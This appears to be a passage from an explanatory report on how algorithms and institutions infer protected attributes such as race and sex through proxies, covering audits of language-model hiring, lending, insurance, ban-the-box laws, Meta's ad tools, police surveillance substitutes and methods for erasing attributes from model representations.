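| DeepSeek | 1.5% | 0.5%* | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Mistral | 1.2% | 0.5%* | 2.5% | 2.9% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The male wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the openly stated gender did so in only four. A rule that removed names, titles and pronouns would leave the more consistent effect in place. However, the male wording included phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", which could reasonably suggest higher pay for anyone. The models may have raised their estimates because of apparent seniority, without inferring gender. Men would still benefit if they describe themselves this way more often than women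 do, but the study did not test that. A language model suggested the phrases, and the researchers did not ask people whether the phrases sound masculine or feminine.

Some other effects were weak or absent. Differences between racial groups varied by model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. The models also recommended jobs, and their lists for men and women had few titles in common. But in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to the same request differed just as much, so ordinary randomness could explain the difference between the men's and women's lists.

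Earlier studies disagree as well. In their review, Keita and colleagues cite An and colleagues (2025), who had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés and found that it gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. Other work in the review found that models preferred white applicants to Hispanic ones, or that recent models had become less biased on race and gender.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. The studies also used different models, and those tested by Tan, Karvonen and Keita are all older than the best models of late 2026. Language models often act on clues to gender and ethnicity, but the direction of the effect is much harder to predict, so an employer has to test the particular model, instructions and decision that it plans to use.

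### Loans that ignore race and sex

Lenders predict whether a borrower will repay, which they can later check. Comparing the predictions with actual repayment can show whether deleting an attribute makes the predictions too high or too low for a group.

Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), explored the question with an imaginary lender and real mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Gillis simulated the defaults by modeling which applications real lenders had turned down, then adjusting the predictions to match published default rates. An imaginary borrower was therefore more likely to default if real lenders had rejected similar people. If prejudice influenced those rejections, it influenced the simulated defaults too. Gillis warns readers not to treat the default figures as facts about real borrowers.

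The imaginary lender learned from 2,000 past clients, with more than 40 variables for each, and predicted the risk of 2,000 new ones. It did not use race but still rated minority applicants as riskier than white applicants overall. This doesn't prove that the model reconstructed race, because the groups may also have differed in income or debt.

To show how much the permitted data reveal, Gillis left out one protected attribute at a time and predicted it from the other variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Lenders with richer data could probably do better. Gillis concludes that formally excluding an attribute "may be meaningless" as a way to stop an algorithm from using it. However, the test shows only that the information was available, which doesn't establish whether a lending model would use it.

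Gillis also argues that excluding race can widen the gaps between groups. This can happen when the same fact predicts different outcomes for different groups. Suppose a bank has 200 minority applicants and 800 others, and knows only whether each one has a long credit history. Applicants with a long history default 6% of the time in both groups. Of those with a short history, 10% of minority applicants and 17% of the others default, perhaps because many reliable minority borrowers never had access to a bank. 60% of minority applicants have a short history, compared with 20% of the others.

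A model without race has to give everyone with a short history the same prediction, which is the average of 14%. The average predicted risk is then:

- Without race: 10.8% for the minority and 7.6% for the others
- With race: 8.4% for the minority and 8.2% for the others

Adding race reduces the gap from 3.2 percentage points to 0.2, because the model no longer treats reliable minority borrowers like riskier people with similarly short histories. In the earlier example of northern and southern postcodes, adding group membership widened the gap. Under the averaging formula, the gap can shrink or grow, depending on whether the model without race overestimates or underestimates the minority's risk.

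Both errors appear in one real lender's data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or gender. The researchers had repayment records for 79,251 loans from 2019 and every variable that the platform's risk model used. The platform didn't know its borrowers' race or gender, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

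The researchers compared the profits from each group of borrowers. If a lender judges risk correctly, the higher interest that riskier borrowers pay makes up for their defaults, and every group should be about equally profitable. A low profit suggests the lender charged a group too little for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore paid low interest rates relative to their actual risk, while women paid high ones.

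The researchers considered other explanations for the gaps. The lender aimed for higher profits on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so this policy should have made loans to them more profitable. The gaps also did not seem to come from some groups being better at shopping around. They remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for.

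The most likely cause was the risk model. The lender did not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The lender's actual prices suggest that its own model made the same errors. Among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

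When Coots and colleagues added the estimates of race and gender, the predictions matched the actual default rates for every group. If race and gender could have been fully inferred from the permitted variables, and the first model had made full use of them, adding the estimates would have changed nothing. Deleting these attributes therefore changed the predictions even with a modern lender's full set of data, which helped Black borrowers and men and cost women money.

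The audit also shows why it matters which gap a law aims to close. Adding race and gender as inputs would make the loans about equally profitable, and the predictions equally accurate, across groups. But in the researchers' simulation, it would also lower approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while raising approvals of women by 1.5 points. US law does not allow the lender to make this change, although the researchers argue that price differences unrelated to credit risk could also be illegal.

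These results come from one lender, and the estimates of race contain errors. The estimates also draw on addresses, so adding them to the model may have added information about neighbourhoods, which could account for part of the improvement. The comparison of profits covers only people who received loans, so a lender that turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random but charged the rest fairly would pass it.

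## What happened when laws removed an input

Four cases can show what organizations do when they lose an input they relied on. A court barred European insurers from using sex to set prices, US states and cities removed questions about criminal records from job application forms, a lawsuit led Facebook to remove demographic details from an advertising tool, and some American cities barred their police from using face recognition. The audit by Coots and colleagues can't show this because the lender they studied did not use race.

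### Sex in car insurance

A 2004 European Union directive required member states to keep sex out of the calculation of insurance premiums and benefits. *End to gender discrimination*, by the law firm HFW, explains that this applied to contracts made after 21 December 2007. But Article 5(2) let countries exempt insurers if statistics showed that sex affected risk, and Britain used the exemption. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled it invalid in 2011. The law firm Pinsent Masons told insurers that they would have to ignore sex when setting prices from 21 December 2012.

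Young women had been paying less than young men because they made fewer or cheaper claims. Less than four weeks after the deadline, Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported that the average premium for British women aged 17 to 19 had risen by £231, or 22.1%, which implies an increase from about £1,045 to £1,276.

The increase suggests that the ban worked, at least at first. If occupation, postcode and type of car had revealed every driver's sex, insurers could have kept charging young women as little as before. Other changes at the time probably hid part of the effect. In Actuarial Post's *'Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*, Simon Douglas of AA Insurance pointed out that premiums were already falling, and that insurers were allowing for new controls on whiplash claims due in April. A few weeks of prices also don't show what happened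 once insurers had time to look for substitutes.

Douglas said the ruling had led insurers to reassess how they used age, occupation, postcode and the model of car. The AA's index of premiums later suggested that they were giving more weight to factors such as occupation. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the rating agency Fitch rejected the suspicion that insurers were using occupation as a proxy for gender. Fitch argued that a job itself indicates driving habits and lifestyle, and cited a 2011 survey by the price-comparison site Confused.com.

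The survey is weak evidence because in 2011 insurers could still charge by sex and didn't need a proxy. Occupation gained weight after the ban, possibly because insurers had neglected a useful factor while they had an easier one, or possibly because it became more useful as a proxy for sex, since most builders are men and most nurses are women. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by putting sex back into the pricing model, but would need the insurers' own claims data.

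Pinsent Masons warned that, even if insurers complied with the ban on the input, relying more on occupation or type of car might be unlawful indirect discrimination. It gave higher premiums for builders as an example.

Average quotes can still differ between people who use the titles Mr, Mrs, Miss and Ms. Confused.com told the consumer organisation Which? that occupation, mileage, claims or convictions could explain this. That may well be right, but an insurer that had found good proxies for sex could give the same explanation.

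### Criminal records on job applications

Many American job application forms used to have a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about this until later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would particularly help black men, who are more likely than other applicants to have a record.

In this case, human recruiters used race, which is normally a protected input itself, as a proxy for criminal records, which the law also protected. An employer who wants to avoid people with records, and can no longer ask about them, may guess from an applicant's name that he is black and therefore assume he is more likely to have a record. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*.

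Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of banning questions about criminal records on job applications. They submitted about 15,000 online applications from invented young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect there in 2015. None of the men had been to college, some had criminal records, and their names suggested they were black or white. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics*, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than black applicants before the bans and 45% more afterwards.

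That is a large change for guessing alone to produce. An employer might refuse to call back anyone known to have a record but otherwise treat the two groups alike. If callback rates were proportional to the share of each group the employer believed had clean records, a 45% gap would require estimates such as 87% for white applicants and 60% for black applicants. Employers may have overestimated the difference that much. But a smaller difference could have the same effect if they called back only applicants who seemed likely enough to have a clean record.

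Under this explanation, black male applicants without records lost the most, because they could no longer show on the form that they had none. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr call the policy "counterproductive" for reducing racial disparity in employment, at least if lawmakers adopt it alone. They suggest better enforcement of the laws against racial discrimination, or larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records. The ban did achieve a narrower aim, since employers who obeyed it could not reject applicants at the first stage for ticking the box.

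*Racial Profiling in Hiring*, a paper from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, disputes the claim that the policy itself harms young black men. Maurice Emsellem of the same group argued that unlawful discrimination was the real problem. An employer who infers a criminal record from a man's race is already breaking the law, so on this view the answer is to enforce that law. Enforcement is difficult because the inference happens in someone's mind, and investigators can't rerun a recruiter's decision with a different name on the same résumé, as they can with a hiring model.

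The evidence on employment is less clear than the evidence on callbacks. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have a job after a ban on asking applicants about convictions. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study*, they found that the bans helped low-skilled African American workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions and so gain less from the bans.

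*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper, re-examined Doleac and Hansen's result after correcting mistakes in their list of which laws applied where. The estimates hardly changed in one large government survey, the Current Population Survey. In another, the American Community Survey, the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant, and the difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that employers in two places discriminated more at the first stage of hiring, but it remains uncertain whether bans across the country left fewer black men in work.

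In the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?*, Doleac suggests that advocates could push to give employers more information, such as evidence of how ready a former offender is to work. An employer who can measure reliability directly has less reason to guess at it from a criminal record or race, just as a car insurer that records sudden braking has less reason to guess how safely someone drives.

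### Facebook audiences without demographic fields

The Facebook case involves machine learning, and researchers could compare both versions of the tool on the same data. An advertiser could give Facebook a list of people, such as its customers, and the *Lookalike Audiences* tool found other users who resembled them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook because landlords could use its advertising options to exclude protected groups. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook built a version of the tool called *Special Ad Audiences* for advertisements about housing, jobs and credit.

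The new version could not consider a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, romantic interests or zip code. It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and similarities in online behaviour. The deleted fields included zip code, a well-known proxy for race, but not race itself.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions the same lists of American voters. Each list had a known bias, such as one that contained 10,000 women and no men. They then ran the same advertisement for Google's search engine for the two resulting audiences and looked at Facebook's figures for who saw it.

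With the all-female list, 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the new one. With an all-male list, the audience was more than 95% male with either tool. When everyone on the list was between 18 and 24, the people reached had an average age of about 22 with either tool. Removing the fields reduced the bias a little, but an employer could still choose to reach an almost entirely male audience.

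This is less surprising given how well Kosinski and colleagues could tell men from women by their Facebook Likes. The tool had no field for gender, but it had plenty of data on behaviour that differs between men and women, so a search for people who behave like the men on a list would mostly find other men.

Facebook does not report the race or politics of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers estimated them indirectly. They uploaded a list of 900,000 white voters from North Carolina, and Facebook estimated that an advertisement could reach 81,000 of them in a day. An audience that Facebook had built from 10,000 other white voters had a daily reach of 397,000. When the researchers excluded the large list from that audience, its reach fell by 37,000, to 360,000. The audience therefore included about 46% of the 81,000 listed voters within reach. The researchers repeated this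 with black voters and with registered Democrats and Republicans.

| Original list | Old tool: same group included | Old tool: other group included | New tool: same group included | New tool: other group included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 61.0% | 16.0% | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | 42.0% | 16.9% | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | 51.6% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | 50.0% | 28.1% | 47.0% | 25.0% |

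In the first row, the old tool included black voters at 3.8 times the rate of white voters, and the new tool at 5.1 times. The ratio did not fall in any of the four rows. But when the researchers repeated the racial test with 20 lists for each group, the new tool was slightly less biased than the old one. The estimates also cover only people on the North Carolina lists, who made up a small part of each audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the results on race suggestive, not conclusive.

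The researchers also tested the tool as an employer might use it. They built a list of Facebook's own employees by generating every possible company email address with up to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched 11,000 of these to users. A job advertisement aimed at people similar to these employees reached an audience that was 88% male, and nearly half of the audience were men aged 25 to 34. An audience built from random Americans was 54% male. An employer with a mostly male workforce could therefore have advertised mainly to men while using the version that Facebook had designed to prevent this.

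The researchers also sent different job advertisements to the audience built from random Americans, which should have been roughly balanced. The people who saw an advertisement for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. The results pointed to a separate bias in Facebook's delivery system, which chooses who within an audience sees an advertisement. Changing the audience tool could not fix that bias.

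### From targeting options to measured audiences

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements, and the two sides settled at once. The department alleged in its announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, that Meta's audience tool and ad delivery system both relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054.

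The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) kept the existing limits on inputs and required Meta to measure outcomes. Meta could not offer housing advertisers any targeting option that described a protected group or seemed to refer to one. It also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and build a *Variance Reduction System*, which compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people who could have seen it.

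The system counts impressions, meaning each time an advertisement appears on someone's screen. Let e be a group's share of all the impressions that eligible users received from any advertiser in the last 30 days, and d its share of the impressions for this advertisement. The variance is then

½ Σ |e − d|

with the sum taken over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, and an advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points. Meta agreed that, among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% would have a variance of no more than 10 points by sex and 81% by race.

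When the people who see an advertisement differ too much in race or sex from the people eligible to see it, Meta raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users, which changes how often the ad wins the automatic auction for a place on their screens. The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user and the latest measurement of that difference, but not anyone's race or sex. This can work only if the summary carries information about race and sex, so the remedy relies on the same redundant encoding that made the earlier one fail.

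Measuring the result also requires inference. Users report their sex, but Meta estimates their race from surnames and zip codes, as its vice president for civil rights explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The 2019 settlement had removed zip code from the audience tool because it could reveal race, which is also why measurement under the 2022 settlement required it.

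In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf equipment and hair care, and labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it, and in 15 of them it was below 5 with the system on. There was less to correct for sex, because the variance was already under 5 points without the system in 15 of the other 18 pairs.

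This is partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads run with the system on, which assumes that the system works. Still, they had chosen products that should attract different racial groups, and the audiences were similar with the system on, which would be odd if it did nothing.

However, advertisements with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six comparisons by race or sex for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Narrowing a gap by showing both groups fewer housing advertisements does not help anyone find a flat. These drawbacks seem avoidable, because an alternative that the researchers tried, splitting the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group for less money.

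Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the targets. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced, because the settlement measures impressions, not people. Large and small campaigns also have equal weight, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving out the biggest 19% of advertisements. In a sample of political advertisements, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. The researchers found that the terms would permit Meta to do this, not that it had done so.

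Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States in October 2023, though it had no legal duty to do so. The system seems to do much less for these advertisements. When the researchers labelled the hair product as housing, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to black users. The share was 55% to 60% with a job or credit label and 60% to 65% with no label. The test covered only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding target mattered more than the software.

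The Department of Justice's page on the case lists five compliance reports by an outside reviewer between June 2023 and October 2024. The reviewer worked from figures that Meta supplied and bought no advertisements of its own. In January 2023 the department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system or to what standard.

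The limits on inputs may last longer. Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, an undated page for software developers, says that advertisements for housing, jobs and financial products go to all genders and generally to everyone aged 18 or over. Such a limit is easy to keep because it requires only one setting in a form and no ongoing measurement.

### Face recognition and its substitutes

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition. The ordinance defines the technology as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person from their face. That definition doesn't cover a process that identifies people from their coats, even if it is just as accurate.

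Police have found ways round such rules without using a proxy. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* describes how officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, asked other law enforcement agencies to run face recognition searches for them. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance limited police searches to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to oversee them. But a non-profit organisation ran face recognition on 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed, and alerted officers when it spotted someone on a wanted list. Police used the alerts in dozens of arrests. Shortly before the *Washington Post* reported on the practice, they said they would suspend it. The rules in these cases left a gap because they restricted who ran the search. A ban on the inference would have left the same gap if it had covered only the city's own police.

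Veritone, a video analytics company, sells software called Track that can substitute for facial recognition. It searches recorded video for people by body size, gender, hair colour and style, clothing, shoes and accessories. An officer can choose a combination of these, and the software assembles a timeline of the matching person's movements across cameras. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or residents' doorbells. The software also uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search for it.

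Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the vision behind Track began with the question of how the company could help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces" (*How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans*, 2025). He added that the software is also useful when a face is hidden. Track had 400 customers at the time, including state and local police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024.

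Veritone's Track may not have replaced face recognition in many places that ban it. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any police force under a ban was using Track. The public sector also made up only 6% of Veritone's business, though it was the fastest-growing part.

How well Track works is also an open question, because Veritone's public claims cover what it can search for but not how often it is right. As a rough calculation, suppose that one passer-by in ten matches a suspect on each of four attributes, such as a grey coat or short hair, and that the attributes are independent. One person in 10,000 would then match on all four, or 20 people a day in a station with 200,000 daily passengers. A detective could look through 20 clips in an afternoon. But clothes and hairstyles tend to go together, so there would probably be more false matches, and the search could miss a suspect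 who takes off a coat.

Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, calls Track a "culling tool" that finds the important parts of long recordings, and denies that it is for general surveillance. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calls it "a potentially authoritarian technology". The ACLU thinks Track differs less from face recognition than the law implies. Its lawyer Nathan Wessler gives the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter and so looks the same to the software every day. He also objects that Track can be used on footage where faces are too small or turned away for face recognition to work.

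Veritone advertises Track as working without personally identifiable information, according to Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes*. Many American laws restrict "biometric data", which usually means lasting characteristics such as a face or fingerprint. Clothes fall outside that definition, but body size might not. If a court counted it as biometric, some of these laws could apply to Track, and Veritone could respond by removing body size from the attributes Track uses. It would be harder to argue that gait is not biometric, because a person's walk does not change with their clothes.

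A ban on face recognition still makes it harder for police to identify people. Face recognition compares a stranger's face with a database of named photographs and suggests a name. Track can show that the person in the grey coat at the station was also outside the bank, but not who that person is. To get a name, an officer needs other evidence, such as a ticket bought with a bank card. Asking another agency to run a face recognition search takes time and means that people there also know about it. Both obstacles probably reduce the number of searches, but nobody can say by how much without counts from before and after a ban.

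A car can supply the missing name, because its number plate leads to a registered owner, who is often the driver. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates, and police can also search its records for a vehicle by type, colour or details such as a roof rack. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a company that promised to read number plates has built a system that can track dissenters.

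Other companies can also add face recognition to the footage afterwards. Kimery (2026) reports in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* that the firm Vidizmo is offering face recognition for data that police export from Flock's cameras. San Francisco's definition would cover that product because it applies to any process that works from a face, whichever company made the camera. The definition would not cover a search for a vehicle by its appearance, such as a blue van with a roof rack.

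## Removing proxies from data and models

Facebook removed zip code from its audience tool along with the protected fields, but the tool could still find men by their behaviour. A stricter law could require firms to remove every proxy, including those that nobody has named. Firms could try to comply by deleting more features, changing how a model learns or what it calculates, or rewriting text before anyone analyses it. Researchers test these methods by acting as an *attacker* who tries to recover the protected attribute from what remains. If a weak attacker fails, that is poor evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

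### Dropping correlated features

The simplest method is to measure how strongly each feature correlates with the protected attribute, then delete every feature above a cutoff. This removes strong proxies such as postcode but leaves weak ones, which can together reveal the attribute. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have the attribute, and some feature is present in 55% of them and 45% of the others. The feature's correlation with the attribute is 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 would keep it. With a hundred independent features like this, a model could distinguish the two groups with an AUC of about 0.92. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 would remove all hundred, but 10,000 features with a correlation of 0.01 would distinguish the groups just as well, and text and browsing records can easily contain that many.

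A better check is to measure how well all the remaining features together predict the attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deleted the feature most correlated with the attribute, trained a new classifier to predict it, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. Before any deletions, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.68 for race in an employment data set to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. For tabular data, the classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up the features' separate effects, so it could miss an attribute that only a combination of features reveals, as the two columns of coin tosses do in Tschantz's example.

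Deleting proxies can help when past decisions were prejudiced. Ceccon and colleagues simulated such prejudice in a data set on income by relabelling some high-earning women as low earners before training a model. With the original labels, the model recognised high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Relabelling a fifth of the women raised the gap to 21 points. The gap grew more slowly as the researchers deleted the features most correlated with sex.

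A deleted feature may also have been useful for a legitimate reason. In the loan example, living in the north has a correlation of 0.75 with belonging to the minority, so almost any cutoff would delete it. In the version where northerners default more often because a factory closed, the bank would then predict a 12% risk for everyone, 6 percentage points too low for northerners and 1.5 points too high for southerners.

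### What models learn without being asked

Photographs and sentences have no columns to delete, but a neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and calculates its answer from that list. Developers can try to remove the banned attribute from the representation.

A network trained for an unrelated task can still learn a banned attribute. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. They then trained a small second network to guess each person's race from the first network's representations. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always naming the most common race. Race was almost unrelated to gender in these photographs, so it should have been of little use to the first network. The second network's accuracy was still 61% to 62% when the first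 had been trained on faces of only one race.

Song and Shmatikov call this *overlearning*, and found it in several kinds of data. They trained another network to tell men from women in photographs of 500 people, and an attacker could identify the person from the network's representations 34% of the time, compared with 1.4% by guessing. They also removed patients' ages from a set of health records and trained a network to predict an index of the risk of death. An attacker could pick a patient's correct age band out of nine 33% of the time, compared with 16% by guessing.

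These results do not show that the first network used race to decide who was a woman. The attacker also needed the representations and many examples with known attributes, half as many as the first network was trained on. A firm that runs its own model could have both. An outsider might obtain representations if a phone does the first part of the calculation and sends the result to a server.

Song and Shmatikov argue that overlearning undermines privacy rules that rely on listing what a model has learned, because the model's developers may not know. They also show that someone can adapt a model trained for a harmless task to recognise a sensitive attribute, even after its owner has deleted the original training data.

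### Training a model to hide an attribute

*Adversarial training* tries to keep the attribute out of the representation while the model learns. An encoder turns each text into a representation. A classifier uses the representation to perform the task, while an adversary uses it to guess the protected attribute. Let h(x) be the representation of text x, y the correct answer to the task, z the attribute, and L the error of a prediction. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce

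L(adv(h(x)), z)

and adjusts the encoder and the classifier c to reduce

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The number λ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute relative to doing the task. These aims conflict whenever the same words are evidence of both y and z. If training succeeds, the adversary predicts the attribute no better than chance, and a developer might conclude that the attribute is gone.

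Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested that conclusion on tweets. In one experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the attribute to remove was the author's race, which earlier researchers had estimated from location and wording. Each group wrote half of the tweets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets. The new classifier predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time.

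They found the same pattern with a second task, which was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, ordinary training | Attribute recovered, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
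| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the first row, but very little of the information about gender or age. It reduced accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points in three of the four cases. The adversary's failure was a poor guide to how much information remained, because the encoder had learned to defeat that particular adversary as the two trained together. The attacker was trained later, when the encoder was fixed.

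Elazar and Goldberg also noticed rarer words in the tweets whose authors' race the attackers identified most reliably. These words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carried about race. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was even higher, at 59.7%.

Using five adversaries together reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%. With ten, or with λ set too high, the model could not learn the task. These were small networks from 2018, and a more powerful attacker might have recovered race more often.

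Adversarial training had reduced recovery of race from 62% to 53% in Song and Shmatikov's face network. They built a stronger attack by training another network to make the censored representations more like uncensored ones, which raised recovery to 59%. They also point out that adversarial training requires developers to list the attributes they want to hide and to have training examples of people with each one. It therefore could not have hidden race in the network that had seen faces of only one race.

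### What LEACE guarantees

Developers can also edit the representations of a trained model, as Karvonen and Marks did when they removed a race direction from hiring models. The method in *LEACE* (2023) provably prevents any *linear classifier* from recovering the removed attribute from the representation. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results.

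A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average representation, so two groups with the same average representation get the same average score. By the usual measures of error, which penalise large mistakes at least in proportion to their size, the classifier then cannot beat one that gives everyone the same answer. *LEACE* also proves the reverse, that if no linear classifier can do better than this, the groups' average representations must be equal. Making them equal is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the edit to work.

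The procedure first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the part that correlates with the attribute and reverses the rescaling:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation, μ is the average representation, W rescales and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, which is a single direction if the attribute has two values. This edit changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that combine a linear transformation with a shift and achieve the guarantee.

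The researchers tested it on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession, using representations from BERT, an early language model. After the edit, a logistic regression attacker could identify gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before the edit, the profession classifier's rate of correct predictions, such as recognising a nurse as a nurse, differed between men and women by about 20 percentage points in a typical profession. The edit reduced that gap to 8 points. But retraining the linear profession classifier on the edited representations widened the gap again to 16 points and raised accuracy slightly to 78.1%.

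The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that, after the edit, one number in the representation is 0 for every man and either −2 or 2 for women, with equal probability. The average is 0 for both groups, so the number does not help a logistic regression distinguish men from women. But a classifier that squares the number would distinguish them perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, then tried to recover them. A linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as LEACE guarantees, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A regulator who accepted the linear test as proof of erasure would have approved representations that still revealed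 most of what they had before.

*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can stop a general nonlinear attacker from recovering the attribute without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in something like encrypted form, so a developer could not find it to remove it.

### Rewriting text

Editing representations protects people only if the firm that runs the model wants to protect them. Someone who writes a forum post can instead remove the clues before publishing it. Masking names and places is not enough, as the post about Sheffield showed, so recent tools use two language models. One infers the writer's attributes from the post and explains its reasoning. The other edits the passages that the reasoning relied on. The first model then repeats the inference on the edited post.

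For the Sheffield post, the guesser might mention "Supertram" and "breadcake", and the editor might replace them with "the bus" and "a sandwich". On the next round the guesser might notice the hill. The process can find clues that no fixed list would contain, but it stops when the guesser runs out of ideas, even if clues remain in the text.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* tested a version called TRACE, which also gives the editor a list of the words that a small model attended to most when guessing. On invented posts, with GPT-4o as both editor and attacker, the share of correct guesses fell from 71% to 27%. On a second collection of invented comments, it fell from 71% to 34%. A language model scored the edited text at 87% for keeping its meaning, staying readable and avoiding invented details. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as editor, the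 score was 81%.

TRACE protected some attributes better than others. Against an attacker based on Meta's Llama 2, it reduced correct guesses from 74% to 7% for location and from 84% to 15% for place of birth, but only from 79% to 53% for gender and from 51% to 41% for income. The researchers note that rewriting has less effect on attributes with few possible values. An attacker guessing gender at random would be right about half the time, so 53% may be close to the best any method could achieve.

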